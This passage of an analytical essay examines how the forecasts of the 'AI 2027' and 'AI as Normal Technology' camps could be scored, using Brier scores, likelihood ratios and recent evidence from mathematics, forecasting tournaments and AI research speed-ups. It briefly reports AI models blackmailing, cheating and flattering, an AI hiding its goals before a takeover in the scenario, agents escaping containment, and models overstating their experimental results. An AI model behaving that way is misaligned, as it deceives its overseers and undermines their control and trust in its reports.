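The normal-technology forecaster said 0.02 because "AGI" sounded like a claim about jobs. Once somebody specifies the criterion, both forecasters can restate their probabilities. Perhaps the normal-technology forecaster would give the laboratory test 0.15 and the jobs test 0.02, and the other would give them 0.5 and 0.2. In the same imaginary 2030, the normal-technology forecaster scores 0.72 on the laboratory question and the other scores 0.25. On the jobs question, they score 0.0004 and 0.04. Each forecaster does better on one question, and the scores reflect what each believed. A difference in meaning can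 therefore ruin the scoring of old forecasts, but both sides can still make new ones that a judge can score.

The restated probabilities would probably still differ. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training and the same data often disagree widely about timelines, even when they use the same definitions. They also say that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust. A single result can't settle whose do, because even a perfect forecaster will see events they gave a probability of 0.02 happen about one time in fifty.

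### What a result says about the theories

We can grade forecasters with the Brier score and compare the theories behind their forecasts with the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of what happened under one theory, divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the old odds between the theories by this ratio gives the new odds.

In this invented example, the fast-takeover forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the other forecaster gives it 0.02. A "yes" is therefore 25 times as likely under the fast-takeover theory, and a reader who thought the two theories equally likely should now be about 96% confident in that one. A "no" is about 0.51 times as likely (0.5/0.98), which lowers the same reader's confidence only from 50% to about 34%. A "no" is less informative because the fast-takeover forecaster gave it a 50% chance.

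If both sides gave an event the same probability, the ratio is 1 whatever happens. Suppose both had given some benchmark a 0.9 chance of saturating by 2028. If it does, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, and if it doesn't, the ratio is 0.1/0.1. A failure would embarrass both sides and might support a third view, but it wouldn't favor either side over the other. This is a practical problem for the two camps. In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, according to the joint statement in Asterisk, were surprised to find none.

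Weaker disagreements could still add up. If one side gives each of five events a 0.6 chance, the other gives each 0.4, and all five happen, the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, in the first side's favor. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the events are independent, and AI benchmark scores tend to rise together. The calculation also requires numerical probabilities. The signatories wrote that some things were "possible" by 2027 or 2028, and that "none of us would be that surprised" by others, which could mean almost any probability.

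### Clear questions and important ones

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting has the same problem with construct validity as benchmarks do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that forecasters must avoid ambiguous outcomes, but they think this leads to narrow milestones, such as the Metaculus exam, that give little information about AI's effects on the world.

The AI Futures Project has tended to do the opposite. Its Automated Coder milestone depends on what a company *would* do if it had to choose between its human engineers and its AI. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked how anyone would know that the milestone had been reached, since no company is likely to face that choice openly. The reader added that AI might make development 10 or 100 times faster but still lack one skill that kept the engineers in their jobs.

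Another exchange under the same post shows a better approach. The Project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader asked whether a 50% chance of AGI by July 2029 meant a 50% chance that AI could by then design and program a robot good enough to win a university robotics competition, if people did the physical work perfectly and allowed few redesigns. The answer was yes. If AI clearly couldn't win, anyone could see that it hadn't met the definition, though winning wouldn't show that it had, because the definition covers so many other tasks.

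Even a clear criterion only works if people stick to it. The *AI 2027* forecasters used a survey to measure how much the public cares about AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* calls this their biggest predictive error and questions whether they chose the right measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader objected that they mostly hear from people who already find AI exciting or alarming. One of the forecasters agreed that readers with no other information should trust the chosen metric over the team's impressions. That seems right. The survey may well have been a poor measure, but forecasters who can replace a measure after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look right.

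### A median with no numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe "the median outcome" and that they have "not tried to quantify probabilities". A median for a single quantity implies a probability. If their median for the share of American work hours done with AI's help in 2035 were 20%, they would be giving a 0.5 chance to any higher share. But their essay describes a whole society, and societies can't be ordered on a single scale to find a median. A judge can't tell from the essay how likely they think it is that, for example, half of all law firms will close by 2035.

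Many of the claims in "AI as Normal Technology" are conditional. For example, the paper argues that AI's effects would arrive slowly even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. Nobody can test this unless progress becomes very fast, and forecasters normally cancel a conditional question instead of scoring it when its condition fails.

The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction. Its forecasters hadn't agreed among themselves whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. In August 2026 they decided that their future forecasts would assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments intervene in 2027 and there is no AGI by 2035, those forecasts will be void rather than wrong. The Project's own *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, proposes about a decade of slower and more transparent development. If people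 follow this proposal, they will never learn whether the Project's dates were right. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless recommend conditional forecasts, because officials want to know what difference a decision would make.

Prescriptions also make the predictions harder to score. Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI is normal technology" a description, a prediction and a prescription, whereas the *AI 2027* team says that its scenario isn't a recommendation and that its goal is predictive accuracy. If governments follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice and AI is still under control in 2040, their prediction will have come true, but perhaps partly because of the advice. If governments ignore the advice and lose control, Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that nobody treated AI as normal technology. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that human choices could make radically different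 futures possible, "including AI 2027".

### Two predictions that are nearly precise enough

Narayanan and Kapoor have made two sharper predictions. They say AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor think good human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, the error that remains because events are partly random. Brier scores, where lower is better, could be used to test this claim. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, even an ideal forecaster can expect a score no better than 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If a human team averages 0.22 on such events, AI can improve on it by only 0.01. But if the team averages 0.22 on more predictable events, where the lowest achievable average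 is 0.10, AI can improve on it by up to 0.12.

Alexander took this to be a claim about biology, and replied that evolution had no reason to give people the best possible Brier scores. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with their tools and training, and that the limit changes, for instance when polling improves. Their answer clears up the misunderstanding but makes the test harder to set up, because the result depends on which tools the human team may use. AI can hardly do much better than a team that may consult the best AI model, but its chances are much better against a team limited to a spreadsheet.

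Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their predictions need to be more precise. They don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting (for example, giving 90% to things that happen 70% of the time) or limited patience in persuasion. They also criticise a study of persuasion in which some participants stood to lose nothing and others only a £20 bonus, which went to charity, but they haven't said how large a sacrifice would be enough. These gaps look fairly easy to fill. For forecasting, the two sides could agree on 500 questions, a list of permitted tools and a winning margin of, say, 0.02.

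### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor made the clearest concession in the joint statement, where they agreed that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if people develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. The statement came out in November 2025, so the decade ends in November 2035.

The concession has some gaps. It requires deployment, so a system that a company kept secret wouldn't count. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their framework might still help if strong AGI came more gradually, and they have argued elsewhere that people won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even afterwards. But this last problem is less serious under the statement's definition, which they signed despite their reservation, because it would be hard to miss AI systems doing virtually everything that top people can and learning new jobs just as well.

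Besides recursive self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor have named another warning sign in their newsletter. They say their claims about non-technological barriers will be tested much more severely once AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. If agents could do most accounting, for example, it would support their claims if firms still took 20 years to reorganise, and count against them if firms took two. However, they describe the core of their thesis as a causal framework rather than any specific impact, so a single failed prediction would not refute it, though repeated failures would leave little reason to use the framework.

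Their prediction that humans will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years can't be confirmed until 2075, though it could be proved false sooner, for example in 2032.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen added no similar concession to the joint statement. They wrote that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade, so its absence in 2035 would count against them, but only moderately. In the August update, Kokotajlo describes using *AI 2027* as a test. He writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then adjusts his dates to match their pace. He allows that reality may be "veering off in a different direction entirely", but gives no rule for recognising this. A delay alone may never refute the scenario, because if events moved at a quarter of the predicted speed, this method would make the timeline four times as long and keep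 the same sequence of events.

The forecasters have mentioned one thing that would change their minds about the dates. If nobody at the AI companies thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, the forecasters would see that as a pretty good reason to expect it later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with longer timelines should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The fast-takeover camp could publish a matching list of reasons to reconsider, which might include a research speed-up that stays below threefold for several years.

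### The moving medians

The *AI 2027* forecasters have published far more numbers than their opponents, so it is easier to see when they change their minds. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates they have given for AGI since 2018. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half they announced that month.

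| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Little changed |

Larsen's median went from 2031 to 2033 between April and November 2025. Kokotajlo's figure for August 2026 comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Project revised its forecasts again in November 2026 after a new report from METR.

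The earlier entries don't all describe the same event, so the problem of shared words arises even within one forecaster's record. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a rough conversion from a 30% chance of the Metaculus milestone by 2040. In 2020 he was forecasting a "point of no return", and in 2023 the date by which AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

Newspapers added another confusion. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The Project complained that reports like this compared the year it had previously considered most likely (its mode) with the output of a new model. Some reports also presented results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

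A mode and a median can differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. The newspapers were right that the dates had slipped, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years and Lifland's by about four.

Changing a forecast isn't a fault, and these medians have moved in both directions. A judge can handle the changes by averaging scores over time, which rewards people who correct themselves early. If someone gives an event a probability of 0.5 for two years and 0.2 for the next three, and it doesn't happen, their average score is (2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04)/5, or about 0.12.

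Medians are the wrong numbers to score, though, because a median of November 2028 means a probability of 0.5 by that date, which scores 0.25 whether or not AGI has arrived. Other points on the forecaster's curve are more useful. According to the same reader, Kokotajlo's August forecast gave AGI a 23% chance by the end of 2027. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, he will score 0.05, which is good. If an opponent had said 1% (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio would be 0.77/0.99, or 0.78. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely would lower their probability for Kokotajlo's from 50% to 44%. The absence of AGI on 1 January 2028 would therefore be only weak evidence against the fast-takeover camp.

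Later dates would be a tougher test. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, gives an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, assuming nobody slows AI down. If it hasn't arrived by January 2035, Halstead's second forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64. Against an opponent who had said 10% for the same date, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2/0.9, or 0.22.

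### The charge of unfalsifiability

Some critics think part of the fast-takeover case can't be tested. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, and write that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

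Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended. They consider a chatbot's good behavior weak evidence about its real motives, because its developers trained it to look friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt anyone's motives this way. Someone who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but this is implausible without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or expect them to be so easy to make friendly, yet afterwards found their theory compatible with both developments.

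Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the book. One argued that logical arguments count alongside experiments, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The same reader added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in today's models, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

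The first reader is right that a theory can be reasonable before anyone can test it, but likelihood ratios show where Barnett and colleagues have a point. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models as just what their theory predicts. Suppose the theory gives such behaviour a 60% chance of appearing in current models and a rival theory gives it 30%. Seeing the behaviour would double the odds of the theory relative to its rival, and not seeing it would multiply the original odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. So anyone who counts such behaviour as evidence for the theory has to count its absence as evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues think the examples fail to support the theory for a different reason, which is that blackmail and flattery are very human.

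The charge of unfalsifiability applies much less to *AI 2027*, which makes dated predictions about models, money and research speed. Its takeover story is the hardest part to test, because an AI that hides its goals would behave well for a long time. But researchers in the scenario catch the AI lying before it takes over, which is a warning sign people could look for. The charge can also be made against the normal-technology camp, since Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis can seem almost tautological, and evidence can't refute a tautology.

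Bets are a traditional way to make people commit to their predictions. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's post about *AI 2027*, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but noted that this doesn't work with people who are certain that doom or utopia will follow soon after AGI, since they would have no use for the winnings. One solution is for the sceptic to pay first, for example by handing over $1,000 today and getting $2,000 back in 2031 if there is still no AGI. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by then at 60% expects to repay $800 on average, so the deal is attractive unless they can get a cheaper loan from a bank.

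### Would Feyerabend's kind of test help?

Feyerabend thought scientists could test two theories against each other, even if the theories had no common language, by checking which one better predicts how trained observers respond. Nobody seems to have applied his model to AI forecasts, but it suggests that each camp could write predictions in its own vocabulary, explain how its members would recognise success, and publish its scores.

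If each camp chose its own questions, the one with easier questions could get better scores. A judge could correct for this by comparing each forecaster's score with the score of a simple rule, such as "last year's trend continues". If the rule's error score is 0.20 and the forecaster's is 0.10, the forecaster has halved the error. But this would show only how well each camp predicts the things it cares about, and a camp that makes excellent forecasts about hospital software could still be wrong about superintelligence.

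Feyerabend's own example offers a better model, a measurement that supporters and opponents of atoms could describe in the same way. The joint statement's remarks about booking a flight to Paris may provide an equivalent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think AI will overcome its occasional spectacular failures at such tasks plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. Every November, referees could have 1,000 volunteers ask an AI agent to book a flight on an ordinary website, count the wrong cities, missing tickets and false confirmations, and compare the total with the record of human travel agents. The rule wouldn't mention AGI, diffusion or control. If "probably" means a 0.7 chance of success by 2035 and "much longer" means a 0.2 chance, success would give a ratio of 3.5 in favour of the fast-takeover camp, and failure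 would give 0.375.

A flight test provides little evidence about takeover, however. Perrin used the kinetic theory to decide what to measure, and the closest equivalent for the fast-takeover theory is how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies. If that speed-up stalls at threefold for years, it will count heavily against the fast-takeover camp. But a twentyfold speed-up wouldn't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they have always said that their argument allows for very fast progress in methods. Einstein had stated in advance what either result would mean for both theories of heat, whereas here a high speed-up would only set up a further test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which is whether institutions outside the laboratory still hold AI's effects to their usual pace.

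## Which disputed predictions have already been tested?

Events have already tested some of the two camps' predictions, although hardly any of them came with resolution criteria. The table covers four of them. "Clean" means that both camps could accept the verdict, even if nobody could score the prediction.

| Who predicted it | Prediction | Situation in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
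| Kokotajlo (2021) | A year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 | Accurate on technology, mostly wrong on social effects | Clean |
| Both camps (2025) | In early 2029, AI still won't be able to "independently discover new science" | AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics | Disputed wording |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | The best AI systems and the best people are about level | Still open |
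| *AI 2027* (2025) | AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 3 times as fast in January 2027 | AI does a lot of research work, but the evidence on overall speed conflicts | Still open |

### What Kokotajlo got right in 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The essay describes the coming years one at a time. In its scenario, by 2026 AI assistants can carry out tasks as well as talk, AI has made propaganda and censorship much more powerful, and people with different politics have retreated into separate parts of the internet.

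Narayanan and Kapoor praised the essay's technical predictions but not its social ones, and Kokotajlo conceded the point in a podcast with one of them. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in AI as Normal Technology that another widely predicted social effect, the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not materialised.

The two sides agreed on this verdict without arguing about what any word meant. But the verdict is rough, because the essay tells a single story that can't be given a Brier score, and a prediction can be right about the direction and still be far off. People also remember this essay because it did well, so finding out how reliable such scenarios are would require grading all the similar ones from 2021, including the forgotten ones.

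The AI Futures Project's checks on *AI 2027* have found political and social errors in both directions. The Pentagon's AI contracts came earlier than forecast, and public concern about AI was lower. Two examples are too few to grade such forecasts, but they fit the pattern of the 2021 essay. If the pattern holds, *AI 2027* will be more reliable about what AI can do than about how officials and generals will respond, and its takeover story depends on both.

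### Has AI independently discovered new science?

In their joint statement, published in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps described an early 2029 in which people would still do most jobs and AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". Within about a year of publication, AI had helped settle several famous open problems.

In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level math problems with their AI models. Mathematicians had chosen the problems because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half "with varying levels of autonomy", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In the summer OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model had found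 each solution for less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't report how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth formula. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages. It comes with millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. People may have been close to the result without AI, since AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) mentions a separate, human-only proof of a more general version that came out the same day.

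In December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved linear rule for moving the points of such a space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as spinning a globe keeps the line through its poles in place. Claude constructed a rule that doesn't, so the answer is no. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the site Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the Lean proof in isolation and that three separate proof checkers accepted it.

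The joint statement defines strong AGI, but it doesn't define "independently" or "science". The two most famous results differ in how much people contributed.

| Part of the work | Riemann hypothesis | Invariant subspace problem |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | A mathematician, in 1859 | Mathematicians, decades ago |
| Finding the argument | Alpöge and Claude | Claude |
| Checking it | Lean | Anthropic's researchers and Lean |
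| Writing it up | No formal paper at the time of the announcement | Claude, with improvements by Anthropic's researchers |

News reports give a person the main credit for the Riemann proof. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes it as the work of a mathematician "with the help of" an AI tool, which isn't independent discovery by AI on any ordinary reading. The invariant subspace result is a much better candidate, because the model found the argument and people then confirmed it.

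People still chose the problem, and that choice can matter a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* argues that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked a model the right question. After OpenAI revealed its ten problems, people found that other models could solve at least some of them without hints. But we don't usually require human scientists to choose their own problems. If a supervisor suggests a famous problem and a doctoral student solves it alone, most people would call that an independent discovery.

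A test can also fix the meaning in advance. In October 2026, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave each AI system one attempt at each of ten problems, with no further interaction. Mathematicians had already solved the problems but hadn't published the solutions, and about 30 referees graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. This tests whether AI can find an argument alone, but not whether it can find a question worth asking.

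"Science" is harder to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the limits of AI research in their original essay. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they say that AI will probably need to interact with people and organisations, or even experiment on them, to extend scientific and social knowledge. Their examples run from drug testing to economic policy, and they expect the social costs of such experiments to limit how fast AI can learn. A proof about prime numbers doesn't test this claim, because mathematicians need no laboratories or patients, and a computer can check a proof once it is in Lean.

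In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) criticises people who redefine the test after every AI success. He recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed to panic once AI agents were breaking out of containment and solving the most famous problems in mathematics, and he calls the later excuses a "neverending shell game". This criticism would be fair against someone who counted mathematics as science until AI became good at it, but it is less fair against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written about experiments seven months before the joint statement and well before these proofs.

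The prediction is best scored as already failed for mathematics and still open for sciences that depend on experiments. The mathematical part can be scored before 2029 because AI systems are unlikely to lose the ability. Both camps could accept this split, but it would do little to decide between them because both signed the prediction. The *AI 2027* signatories can claim a small advantage, since they wrote that they agreed "only barely" with the picture of early 2029 that includes the prediction.

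### AI against trained forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, especially by teams of people using simple automated tools, has been tested more directly. The usual human standard is superforecasters, a small group whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be far more accurate than other people.

Metaculus runs regular tournaments between AI forecasting systems (bots) and ten professional human forecasters (Pros). It hides the Pros' answers so the bots can't copy them. It then picks the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros didn't answer, combines each team's forecasts, and compares the teams on the questions both answered. In the table, 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

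| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros were still ahead of the bots in the summer of 2026, but if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. In the spring, the Pros had done better on 64% of the questions, but the bots had nearly caught up because they won many of their questions by larger margins, according to Metaculus. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

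A bot also won the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which people and AI systems compete, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports. No AI had won a seasonal cup before, and Metaculus users had given it a 15% chance. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and a lucky win by one of the bots becomes more likely as more of them enter.

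The other main source of evidence is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate the gap would take about 15 months to close. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets.

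*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the comparison. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate statistically how the same people would do on newer questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but these working conditions do differ from those of the teams that Narayanan and Kapoor described. The Institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

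Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench gives them the current price for some questions, and one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the prices they were given. The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median. So on these questions people haven't shown they can improve on the market either, and a tie between people and AI may mean only that both stay close to the price.

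Some researchers instead test AI on events that have already happened, which is quicker but risks letting it find the answer online. In one such test, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108 and the superforecasters had 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concludes that nobody has yet tested the claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out such leaks or statistical noise.

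Neither benchmark isolates geopolitics. Typical Metaculus questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. In the spring the bots did better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no questions, though the samples were small. An AI system could therefore match human forecasters overall because it is good at estimating quantities, and still be worse than them at predicting wars.

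Still, the direction is clear enough to have changed some minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he now thinks they are close, partly because they can solve important open problems in mathematics. He has been working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

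For now, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction stands, because a tie isn't meaningful outperformance.

### Savanna-dwellers and people with laptops

The two sides also argued about which humans this prediction meant. Alexander and colleagues replied to it in 2025 with several arguments that forecasting has no "human level". The best forecaster in a village of 100 people will probably be worse than the best in a city of a million, and better methods also raise the limit. An observer might have wrongly taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. They compare this mistake to concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles an hour because the fastest human runs at that speed.

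Their last argument was that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to take people exactly to the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had rejected this picture of human ability in a section of their essay called "Human ability is not constrained by biology". When they wrote about humans predicting elections, they meant people with modern tools, including AI, not prehistoric people without them. In chess, a computer gains a decisive advantage by doing a huge number of calculations, but they think a trained team of forecasters with fairly simple software can get almost all the accuracy that the available data allows.

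They are right that the savanna argument misses their claim, but they treated the weakest part of the reply as the whole reply. Alexander and colleagues had noticed the condition about tools and even praised it as a correct description of the state of the art. Their argument from history is about people with tools, so the correction doesn't refute it. If every earlier limit turned out to be temporary, why should the limit for today's teams be different?

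Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that the limit on accuracy moves. Better polls make elections easier for everyone to predict, so the improvements since 1980 don't show that forecasters at any given time were far from what the data then allowed. Both sides can understand and test this claim about how much accuracy remains to be gained. The confusion over "human" therefore seems to have been an ordinary misreading that a paragraph of explanation could fix.

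In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander calls the prediction "a great test case" and admits to having found no decisive refutation. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, Alexander would take this as a sign that Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If it keeps improving, Alexander thinks people should worry about those skills too. Alexander expects to have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two.

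A plateau would be harder to interpret than Alexander suggests. It could mean that forecasters had reached the irreducible error, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor on forecasting but would be little evidence about research, where wrong answers usually aren't due to chance. The best AI systems might also stop improving because they rely on market prices, or the people they compete with might improve by using AI. The change between the spring and summer tournaments was much smaller than the one before it, but scores had varied a lot in earlier seasons, so this is weak evidence of a plateau.

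The next dispute could be over the meaning of "outperform". Alexander paid $8 for an AI system's forecast of whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and gave a probability of 7%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. If AI is no more accurate than the best people but produces forecasts thousands of times more cheaply, the fast-takeover camp could say that AI has outperformed them in every way that matters to a business. Only accuracy should count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because their argument about irreducible error concerns accuracy, though the distinction won't matter to a company that replaces its analysts.

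### Is AI speeding up AI research?

*AI 2027* gives exact figures for its AI R&D progress multiplier. In the much vaguer joint statement, both camps wrote that automating part of AI research would leave the rest as a bottleneck, so total progress would speed up, "but not dramatically so", until strong AGI arrives.

The two forecasts are easier to reconcile than they look, because the multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, and growth in computing power accounts for about half of AI's improvement. If AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast and computing power grows at the same rate as before, overall progress is 1.25 times as fast. With a multiplier of 3, it is twice as fast. Whether a doubling is "dramatic" is subjective, and the signatories may have had different thresholds in mind.

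OpenAI published some of the most detailed evidence in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that, when given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

This doesn't give a multiplier, but an invented example shows roughly what speedup it might imply. Suppose that tasks of this size make up half of a research project, and that a task takes no human time if an agent completes it. If agents completed 23% of these tasks, the project would go about 1.13 times as fast, and at 46% it would go about 1.3 times as fast. Completing all of them would only double the speed. To reach a multiplier of 3, agents would have to take over much of the longer work too. The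 example ignores the time people spend checking the results, and researchers may choose which tasks to hand over based on what they think agents can do.

Google DeepMind looked at overall progress instead. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A multiplier of 1.5 could easily go unnoticed in such an index because it would raise the overall rate by only a quarter, but a multiplier of 3 would be much harder to miss. The scenario is about a single leading company, so one company's result doesn't rule out a faster rate at another.

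METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The fast-takeover camp can reasonably count this acceleration in its favour, but the calculation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research and how much from people or additional computing power.

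Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI can come up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are weaker evidence that AI can invent.

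This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that good ideas don't increase as fast as research output. It also doesn't contradict *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes better than the best human researchers only when the multiplier reaches 25, later in 2027. A company could triple its speed by automating experiments while people still supplied most of the ideas, as long as coming up with them took little time.

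None of these figures measures what *AI 2027* forecast, so the prediction would remain unresolved even if both camps accepted them all. To test the prediction, a company would have to compare its algorithmic progress with what the same researchers would have achieved without AI. It could estimate the latter by giving some teams less access to AI for a few months, but few companies in a race would want to do that.

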